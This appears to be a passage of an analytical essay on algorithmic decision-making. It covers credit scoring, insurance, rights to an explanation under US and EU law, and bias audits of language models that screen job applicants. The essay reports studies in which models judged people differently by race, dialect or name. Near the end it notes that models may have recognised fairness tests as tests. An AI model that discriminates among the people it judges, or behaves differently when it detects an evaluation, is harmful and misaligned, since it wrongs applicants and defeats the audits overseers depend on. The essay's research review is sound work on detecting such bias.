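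They found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but only partial or circumstantial evidence of any of them in Velogica. They attribute gaps like this to companies' secrecy and a shortage of research. Some of the flaws may also be milder in life insurance, because insurers can count deaths far more reliably than courts can count crimes.

Defenders of prediction compare it with the alternatives. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that the usual alternative in government, a rule based on categories, is often worse. Officials rarely state the rule's goal precisely or test whether the rule achieves it, and organized groups lobby to be included. Human judgment, another alternative, is inconsistent and biased, and Sendhil Mullainathan has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. In 2018 he, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City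 arrest records that an algorithm could have let judges jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants before trial without any increase in missed court dates. If that is right, refusing to use predictions also harms people, by keeping defendants in jail who could have been released.

Kleinberg and colleagues earlier argued that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to predict rain, but not the umbrella's effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case like this, because decisions about people nearly always change what those people do. They add that a simple formula, which an official could work out by hand, is often about as accurate as machine learning, and that governments could test their rules if they chose to. Wang and all three colleagues later contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social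 Systems* (2025), which argues for designing and evaluating such systems by the effects of the decisions they lead to.

Many organizations say that a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This eases the worry that an arbitrary choice of model might decide who gets in. But the finding doesn't show that the reviewers were catching the models' mistakes, as the paper acknowledges.

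In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) think the emphasis on accuracy, fairness and efficiency misses the main question of who is entitled to decide. Being much better with money than your friend does not entitle you to manage her savings. Wang and colleagues treat the three standards as necessary but not sufficient, so the two papers are compatible. Stone and Mittelstadt add that laws passed by a legitimate government may already give insurers the authority they need to set premiums.

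Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right for bail, where the defendant cannot refuse and a mistake takes away his freedom. But judges' intuitions and officials' categories should meet the same burden, and many would fail. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

### What the public thinks

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked Americans whether it was fair for courts to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. Their main survey had 576 respondents, 196 from an online work platform and 380 chosen to resemble the national population. In the online group, 95 percent thought it fair to use the current charges and 94 percent the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26 percent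 thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends, and 21 percent education and behavior at school.

The researchers also asked people to rate each kind of information on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy, whether the defendant could control it, and whether it caused the outcome. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74 percent of their explanations, far more often than anything else. A simple statistical model using only the eight ratings correctly predicted 88 percent of the online group's fairness judgments, compared with about 57 percent for calling everything fair. The two properties connected with discrimination did not contribute significantly to the model.

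People seemed to reach verdicts from the properties in the same way, but they disagreed about which facts had which properties, especially where causes were involved. In 2021, Michele Albach and James Wright extended this research to other kinds of decision and found that a model trained on answers about one kind could predict judgments about another. This fits Kiviat's finding that people judge the same data differently in different markets, because they may apply the same standard of relevance to insurers and lenders and get different answers.

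Kiviat's survey, from February 2019, had 1,095 respondents and was designed to represent American adults. It covered 16 kinds of data each for insurance and lending, and respondents read scenarios in which every kind helped to predict claims or missed loan payments. Respondents who approved of using a kind of data mostly said that it was logically connected with the outcome, and mentioned the statistics much less often. The most common objection was that the data lumped together people who were morally different. Half of respondents thought it fair for insurers to record how hard someone brakes and turns, but only about 30 percent thought it fair to record when they drive. One respondent wrote about driving times, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

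That remark suggests a narrower complaint about groups. Kiviat's respondents objected to being grouped with people whose conduct they thought was worse, but generally not to grouping itself. They cared about control for a similar reason, since a low credit score might reflect either medical bills or carelessness.

People may also object to who or what makes the decision, regardless of the facts used. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 71 percent opposed letting artificial intelligence make final hiring decisions, and 7 percent favored it.

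Surveys can show which complaints people will make, and whether they accept a practice that depends on their cooperation. They can also show where evidence might reduce a disagreement. If people disagree about using neighborhood because they disagree about its effects, research could bring them closer together. But the answers depend on what people have in mind. Kiviat's scenarios did not mention who would pay more or less if insurers stopped using some kind of data, and respondents who learned that their own premium would rise might have answered differently.

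A majority can also be wrong. Kiviat notes that people once defended paying married men more by saying that these men had families to support. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of Enron until its fraud came to light, and that people grow reluctant to question institutions they deal with every day. So an insurer can learn from a finding that 75 percent of Americans accept the use of speeding tickets that few customers will complain, but to show that the use is fair, it still needs the argument those customers would give.

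## Reasons owed to the person and what they leave out

A person needs to know which facts a decision about her rests on before she can argue that it is unfair. Many laws therefore entitle people to a *statement of reasons*, in which the decision-maker tells them which factors decided their case. A person may also want to know why those factors should have counted, and the statement can leave this out. For example, a lender could honestly tell her that it refused her because her car has red upholstery, without explaining why upholstery should matter.

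### Models that nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

People who complain that algorithms are "black boxes" often confuse the two questions. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, trace the confusion to two different properties of machine-learning models. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complicated, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them in practice, even with access to the code. A tree-based model with thousands of splits is an example. A model is *nonintuitive* when people can see its rules but cannot see why those rules should hold. If an insurer's entire model were a base rate plus 10 percent for red upholstery, customers could see the whole rule and still not understand why upholstery color should affect their premium.

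The remedies are different too. Engineers can make an inscrutable model easier to follow by limiting it to a few variables, or use software to estimate which variables mattered most in a particular case. Neither method helps with the upholstery rule, because it is already simple.

Selbst and Barocas accept that such techniques could bring a machine-learning system into line with existing law, but they doubt that this would help anyone decide whether the basis for a decision is defensible. People usually judge that by intuition, reading the explanation and asking whether it makes sense. But companies value machine learning partly because it finds relationships that nobody would have guessed, so intuition is a poor guide to whether a rule is sound. Selbst and Barocas want developers to explain how a model came to have its rules as well as what the rules are. This would reveal things that inspecting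 the finished model cannot, such as why the developers chose to predict one outcome and not another.

### What an American lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976, hoping that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less and that rejected applicants would learn how to improve their credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers for most lenders, sets out the details. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must either give its reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It must give specific, principal reasons, so "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough.

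The CFPB's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose its actual reasons, such as "age of automobile", even if their relationship to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

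This is a good rule for keeping lenders honest, because it stops them from replacing an odd but true reason with a sensible but false one. But it only requires them to disclose a nonintuitive factor, not defend it. The general rule on what lenders may consider is just as permissive. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, explains in its guide *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* that a lender may use any information it obtains to evaluate creditworthiness, as long as it does not use that information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. Actuaries under Standard No. 12 at least have to show that a characteristic is related to losses.

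Regulation B's disparate-impact test has long required a lender to justify a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. The lender must show that the practice meets a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice would meet it equally well. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test. Fair-housing and consumer groups objected in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the change would overturn five decades of official interpretation. The proposal would leave the refusal notice as the main thing a lender owes an applicant who does not allege intentional discrimination.

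A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the company that supplied it and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The Act's basic duty to notify people also covers insurers, employers and landlords who act on a credit report, so if a driver pays more for insurance because of her credit record, the insurer should tell her.

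Regulators have changed their advice on algorithms more than they have changed the rules. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders they must give specific reasons even when a complex model makes them hard to identify. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not change the statute or the regulation that the circular interpreted. The bureau was still publishing the commentary about actual reasons in August 2026.

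The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the checklist of common reasons in the official sample forms. Lenders may rely on the checklist only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the actual principal reasons. If a lender used a model and rejected an applicant because of her profession, it should not tick "insufficient income". The bureau was worried about data from outside the application, which it said might be "not intuitively related to their finances", in a passage quoted by the credit-data trade association CDIA. The National Consumer Law Center's legal library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but, as of February 2026, had no such note on the 2023 one.

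### One refusal notice

Suppose that a lender scores applicants on five factors and lends to anyone with at least 200 points. One applicant gets 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 70 | 66 | 78 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 42 | 46 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 44 | 45 |
| Age of automobile | 15 | 30 | 28 |
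| Recent credit applications | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 220 |

The CFPB commentary allows several ways of picking the principal reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which she fell furthest below people who only just passed, which are her car (15 points), her card balances (12) and her time in the job (4). Or it may compare her with all applicants, which gives her card balances (16), her car (13) and her payment record (8). If the lender lists three reasons, both versions of the notice are correct, but only one includes her payment record, although her application and the model are the same.

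If the lender makes the first comparison, the applicant receives a letter listing "age of automobile", "balances compared with credit limits" and "length of employment". The letter is useful because she can ask for a correction if the lender has recorded her three-year-old car as 13 years old, and she now knows that paying down her credit cards may help. She still does not know whether her car was too old or too new, or how much its age mattered.

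The letter doesn't help settle whether a car's age should count. Suppose the lender's records show that 8 percent of past borrowers with cars over ten years old failed to repay, compared with 5 percent of the rest. That would be some evidence that a car's age predicts repayment.

Even if the gap held up in further tests, it could have several explanations. Old cars break down, and people who cannot get to work may lose their jobs. Or people with old cars may tend to have less in savings. In that case, the lender could ask about savings instead, and an applicant who has kept her car for 15 years to save money has a fair complaint. Or old cars may be more common in one ethnic group, and the factor may be a proxy for race. The words "age of automobile" are equally accurate in all these cases.

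The notice could also lead her to take out a loan elsewhere to buy a newer car. She would probably gain points for the car while becoming less able to repay.

### The European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person explicitly agrees to. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

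A German woman found a gap in these protections when a lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked.

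In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. When lenders rely on a score this heavily, producing it is unlawful unless an exception applies.

The second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. An expert it appointed thought she needed, among other things, the mathematical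 formula and the value she had received for each factor.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

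The Court suggests a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one fact about a person, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the decision changes. If the lender in the earlier example gives 35 points for a car less than five years old, it could tell the applicant that with such a car she would have scored 200 and got the loan. That is much more informative than "age of automobile", but it still answers only the first question.

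European law offers some help with the second. The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and the CJEU confirmed that companies using automated scoring must meet this requirement and be able to demonstrate that they do. A European applicant could therefore object that her car is irrelevant. But if "relevant" only means "predictive", the lender can fully answer her objection with its figures of 8 and 5 percent.

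German law allows a company to use a score only if a scientifically recognized statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the forecast, and the data are not exclusively addresses. The required justification is therefore statistical, with a single moral exception that a company can avoid by adding one more fact to the address. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

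### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

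Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that this may limit Article 86's practical impact. Article 86 should matter most where a person makes the final decision with help from an AI system, since the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

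Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. An amending law published that July left this date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which of the listed systems are high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for those rules as 2 December 2027. Because the right in Article 86 depends on this classification, it will probably have little effect until then, and lenders are unlikely to face many requests under it.

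Some operators may not face these rules until much later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes an exemption for high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect. The Act will apply to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its old scoring model could remain outside Article 86 for years. BEUC has asked for official guidelines that would encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse a request for an explanation.

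### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral claim to explanations, whatever the law provides. She bases it on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to stand up for one's own interests and values within the institutions that shape one's life. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

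1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. They need to know an institution's rules beforehand, so that they can plan. They need to know afterwards how it applied the rules, so that they can spot mistakes and hold someone responsible.
3. They often cannot find this out unless the institution explains it, especially when it relies on an opaque algorithm.
4. Explaining does not usually cost the institution so much that the cost outweighs their interest.
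5. So the institution owes them an explanation.

Vredenburgh thinks people are owed an explanation of what is supposed to justify the rules as well as how the rules led to the result. That is more than either American law or the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling clearly gives the applicant with the old car.

One could object to the third step that other people can protect the applicant's interests. For example, few passengers understand how an aircraft works, so they rely on inspectors who do. This is a fair point about safety, where passengers and inspectors want the same thing. It is weaker for loans, because an inspector who checks that a model is accurate and legal will not notice that the lender has the wrong age for the applicant's car.

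Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, object to the idea on different grounds. The usual way to explain an inscrutable model is to build a second, simpler one that imitates it. For example, software can make small changes to an applicant's data, record how the original model's output changes and fit a simple formula to the results. Babic and Cohen object that the formula is made up afterwards and is not the basis of the original model's decision. They conclude that such explanations often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons or support judgments of blame, which is roughly what Vredenburgh wants explanations to do. Where understanding matters most, they would prefer lawmakers to require *interpretable* models, which are simple enough to understand directly, and to admit that these will sometimes be less accurate.

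Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends simplified explanations when their purpose is to help people assess whether a decision is justified. We accept people's justifications for their own decisions without expecting them to describe what their neurons did. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of how a system works, but it does not help if the simplified explanation names the wrong factors. The same worry applies to the reasons a language model generates for its own decisions.

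Babic and Cohen's objection is strong against a legal duty that companies can meet with an imitation of the model. It does not refute Vredenburgh's claim where the model is simple. The lender's five-factor scorecard is fully interpretable, and the 15 points for the applicant's car are a real part of why she failed. But the scorecard also shows a limit of Babic and Cohen's remedy, because an interpretable model can be as nonintuitive as any other. The lender has not told anyone why it counts the age of her car, even though everyone can see that it does.

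A letter to the applicant may be the wrong place to answer that, because the evidence for a factor is the same for everyone and most people could not check it. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, argues that explanations matter as much to the people who design a decision system as to the people it judges, because those who set its goals, choose its criteria and apply them need to understand one another. American insurance regulators already ask for explanations about the variable rather than the customer. A lender could do the same by writing out its case for each factor once, with the repayment figures, the suspected reason for the link and the alternatives it tried. It could show any trade secrets to a regulator, as the CJEU requires for individual explanations. An applicant whose letter mentioned the age of her car could then look up the lender's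 case for using that factor, or find someone able to challenge it.

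## Limits on what a language model may use in judging a person

The lender with the five-factor scorecard could publish its case for each factor because it had chosen the factors in advance. A company that gives whole applications to a language model has no such list of factors. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to respond to any text it receives, so an employer can give it a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its AI screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

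### What an insurer has and a language model may lack

Actuarial standards take several things for granted that an employer using a language model may not have.

| | Insurer pricing cars | Language model screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Facts considered | A list of variables that regulators can inspect | Anything in the file, and whatever the model infers from it |
| Target | The cost of claims | Often vague, such as "a strong candidate" |
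| Evidence | Past losses for each variable | Often none |
| Weight of a fact | Set by a formula | May change with the rest of the text |
| Reviewer | An actuary and often a state official | Possibly nobody outside the company |

The lack of a target is easy to overlook. An employer that asks a language model for strong candidates has not said whether it wants people who sell more, stay longer or get on with the manager. Even if it chooses one of these targets, it learns only how the people it hired turned out, so it cannot check whether the model was right about those it rejected.

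A language model can change how much weight it gives a person's race or sex when someone adds text to the prompt that has nothing to do with that person, whereas an insurer's factor for a speeding conviction stays fixed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names that signaled race and sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a plain version of the test, race made almost no difference. Then they added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Three leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, chose to interview Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the employer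 also asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

A model can also act as an *agent*, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. It might then collect facts about an applicant that neither she nor the employer supplied.

Someone who wants to keep a trait such as race out of these decisions can try to withhold the information that reveals it, stop the model from inferring it, or prevent it from affecting the outcome.

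### Withholding information

Even after an employer deletes names, photographs and dates of birth from files, a trait such as gender may still be recoverable from what remains. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the researchers assigning gender at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified it correctly 81 percent of the time. Trying to recover the trait from the edited files is therefore a better check than searching them for the deleted details.

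The way people write can also signal their race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models with tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some of the tweets were translations of each other, so only the dialect differed. The researchers put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

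They also invented trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in standard English. A court would have other evidence, so these figures do not estimate what would happen in a real trial. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a 2023 version of GPT-4.

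Later models have shown the same prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets in dialect worse, and the gap widened when they received both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten models, which associated African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives related to housing.

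An employer could have software rewrite every application in the same style before the model judges it. That would conceal how well applicants write, which matters in some jobs, and the software might introduce new differences between applicants. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the last sentence, on how well the applicant suited the job, sometimes changed. For one applicant for chief executive, the summary listed "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's.

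Withholding details that might reveal a trait such as race also removes useful information. The name of a college, for example, can reveal an applicant's race, but it can also be evidence of their education. The more of these details an employer deletes, the less reason it has to use a model that reads free text.

### Preventing inferences

A rule could instead let the model read the name of the college but forbid it to infer the applicant's race from that name. Compliance with this rule is much harder to check. Asking the model is not enough, because its answers about a group can differ from how it treats the group's members. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with people who wrote in African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

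Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the trait there. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race. They then corrected the activations for every new applicant:

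v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction for race, and v·u measures how far *v* points in that direction. The constant *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages of v·u. If the averages were 2 and 6, *b* would be 4. The correction would subtract 2 units of *u* for an applicant who measured 6 and add 2 units for one who measured 2, so both would end at 4. Like the discrimination-free insurance price, the correction replaces the model's estimate of a person's group with the same value for everyone.

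They tried this correction on four models whose inner workings are public. One of them, Mistral Small, had favored Black candidates by 11 points when the prompt included company details. After the correction, gaps across all models and settings were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The correction also helped when a college was the only clue to race. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership of an alumni group, from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates. A college can also indicate prestige or region, but the correction for race, which the researchers had built from other texts, removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were using college as a proxy for race.

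An employer that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot make this correction, because only the developer can reach the activations. Someone also has to decide which traits to neutralize and find examples of each. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female).

A ban on inferences may also cover inferences that do not affect decisions. A model that associates a surname with wealth may never use the association when it chooses whom to interview. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns against treating such an association as evidence that the model uses it in decisions. People also sometimes want a model to notice a trait, for example when an applicant mentions a disability and needs an interview in an accessible building.

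### Testing a trait's influence on the decision

The remaining approach is to let the model read and infer anything, and use a counterfactual test, like the one the CJEU suggested for credit scores, to check whether the trait changes its decisions. Suppose an employer submits 1,000 applications twice, first with a name common among white Americans and then with one common among Black Americans. Assume for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

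| | Accepted with second name | Refused with second name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with first name | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Refused with first name | 70 | 430 | 500 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 decisions, changing the name turns 70 refusals into acceptances and 30 acceptances into refusals. The acceptance rate rises only from 50 to 54 percent, but 100 decisions, or 10 percent of the total, depended on the name. If 50 decisions had changed in each direction, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same even though 100 decisions still depended on the name.

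The two figures are relevant to different complaints. A regulator worried about one group losing jobs to another will look at the 4 points. An applicant with the second kind of name who is among the 30 lost her interview because of her name, and her complaint stands even though people with such names did better on average.

Gao and colleagues found a real case much like this. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked 14 models whether to accept each candidate, using 24,024 pairs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white-sounding names, and several favored Black-sounding ones, by as much as 3 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, the gap was 0.14 points,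 but the model gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent. It favored the white-sounding name in 871 of these and the Black-sounding name in 904.

Some of those changes may have been unrelated to names. Language models can give different answers to identical text, even at settings meant to prevent it, and Gao and colleagues did not report running the same name twice. Inconsistency alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, which is what they found for GPT-5.4-mini, and would hardly ever produce a split of 70 to 30. An employer can measure the inconsistency by submitting each application again under the same name. If 60 of the 1,000 answers changed even though the name didn't, only about 40 of the 100 changes in the example would need another explanation.

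Nghiem and colleagues included such a control. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the summary's last sentence, the tone also changed greatly when they reran the model with the same name. So new names mostly affected cases on which the model was already unstable. This weakens the charge of discrimination, but the applicant can still complain that the decision was arbitrary.

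They also had two models score the applicants out of ten, with six as the pass mark. When the models scored the résumés themselves, swapping one name for another changed the result in 5.6 percent of comparisons for one model and 2.9 percent for the other. When they scored only the last sentence of the summary, the figures rose to 8.8 and 10.2 percent. Yet differences between racial and gender groups became negligible, so an auditor who compared only group averages would have preferred using the summaries, even though the results were less stable.

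Group averages can also hide consistent discrimination. In the experiment that Bot Mutiny describes, the average gap between men and women was near zero because women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. Earlier researchers who pooled a vendor's data had found little harm to minority groups. This study examined each position separately and found that 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to count as adverse impact under US employment standards.

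A counterfactual test also needs a clear account of what it changes. Changing an applicant's name may alter the model's impression of her class or birthplace as well as her race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that a changed decision shows only what influences the model. It is not evidence that the trait affects job performance.

### What the newest tests found

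The most careful recent test of whether names that signal race affect models' judgments is reassuring. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating them from 1 to 5, giving a yes or no, or ranking four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The rating gap in hiring was 0.047 points in favor of applicants with Black-sounding names. In the rankings, being listed first helped a person about as much as any racial difference did, or more.

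The models may have detected that they were being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them sets of applications that differed only in name and asked what the request was for, 89 percent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked every such set as a tie. They also ranked applications as ties when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were suppressing a preference. But a tie between obviously identical candidates reveals little about how a model would treat two people whose résumés differ. The researchers therefore also varied the quality of the applications to disguise the comparison, and again found no significant racial gap in the rankings.

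This result concerns group averages for names in short, plain requests, so it doesn't conflict with the findings on dialect or with the gaps that appeared in older models when Karvonen and Marks added details about a company. Someone would have to repeat those experiments on current models to know whether the gaps remain.

Race and sex may no longer be the most important traits to test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models 3,000 short cases they had written in ten fields. Changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.2 percent of decisions, while changing only punctuation or a synonym altered about 5 percent. Changing the prestige of a source or credential altered 5.8 percent overall and 22.6 percent in finance, where a model might recommend buying a share when a star analyst provides the figures but not when an amateur blogger provides the same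 ones.

A counterfactual test can find an influence only if someone thinks to test for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that searches automatically for possible influences on language models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The software found effects of race in five models, and an effect of speaking Spanish that the researchers had not seen reported before.

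Even a complete list of existing prejudices might not be enough for a model that learns from the results of its decisions, because it can form new ones. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned whether each hire had succeeded. All the groups were equally able. In earlier rounds with human players, someone who had hired a doctor from one group, the Tufa, and got a bad result tended not to hire another. The models developed stereotypes even more readily. Because the groups were invented, no law or developer could have listed them as protected beforehand.

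### Legal bans and developers' rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits two ways of judging people because of the grounds they rely on. One is *social scoring*, which means evaluating people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices*, social scoring is illegal if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. The ban covers companies as well as governments.

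The first condition turns a common moral intuition into law, since the Americans Kiviat surveyed also expected information to be used only in its proper setting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a life insurer that sets premiums using a bank's unrelated data on customers' spending. This resembles the American practice of pricing car insurance by credit history.

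The other ban covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban does not prohibit all crime forecasting. The Act lets the police use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Both bans are harder to enforce against a model that reads free text. If an agent screening tenants finds an applicant's old posts about a divorce and then gives her a low score, someone would have to rerun the case without the posts to establish that they counted against her. The word "solely" is similarly hard to apply. A file may contain both a personality assessment and a record of threats, but the model may not have used the record. A regulator could delete the record and see whether the forecast changes. If it never does,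 the forecast may rest on personality alone.

AI developers also publish rules for how their own models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which dates from the February 2025 version. Under this rule, the model should apply consistent standards and treat people differently only for a relevant and justified reason. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions about jobs, credit or insurance without human review.

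Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company intends them to have. Businesses that deploy Claude may not direct it to discriminate illegally against its users. But a job applicant whose résumé Claude reads is not usually a user, since the employer gives the instructions. She has to rely on the document's more general commitments to fairness and to avoiding harm. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor makes the related criticism that the document is addressed mainly to Claude and seems to underplay its effect on individuals.

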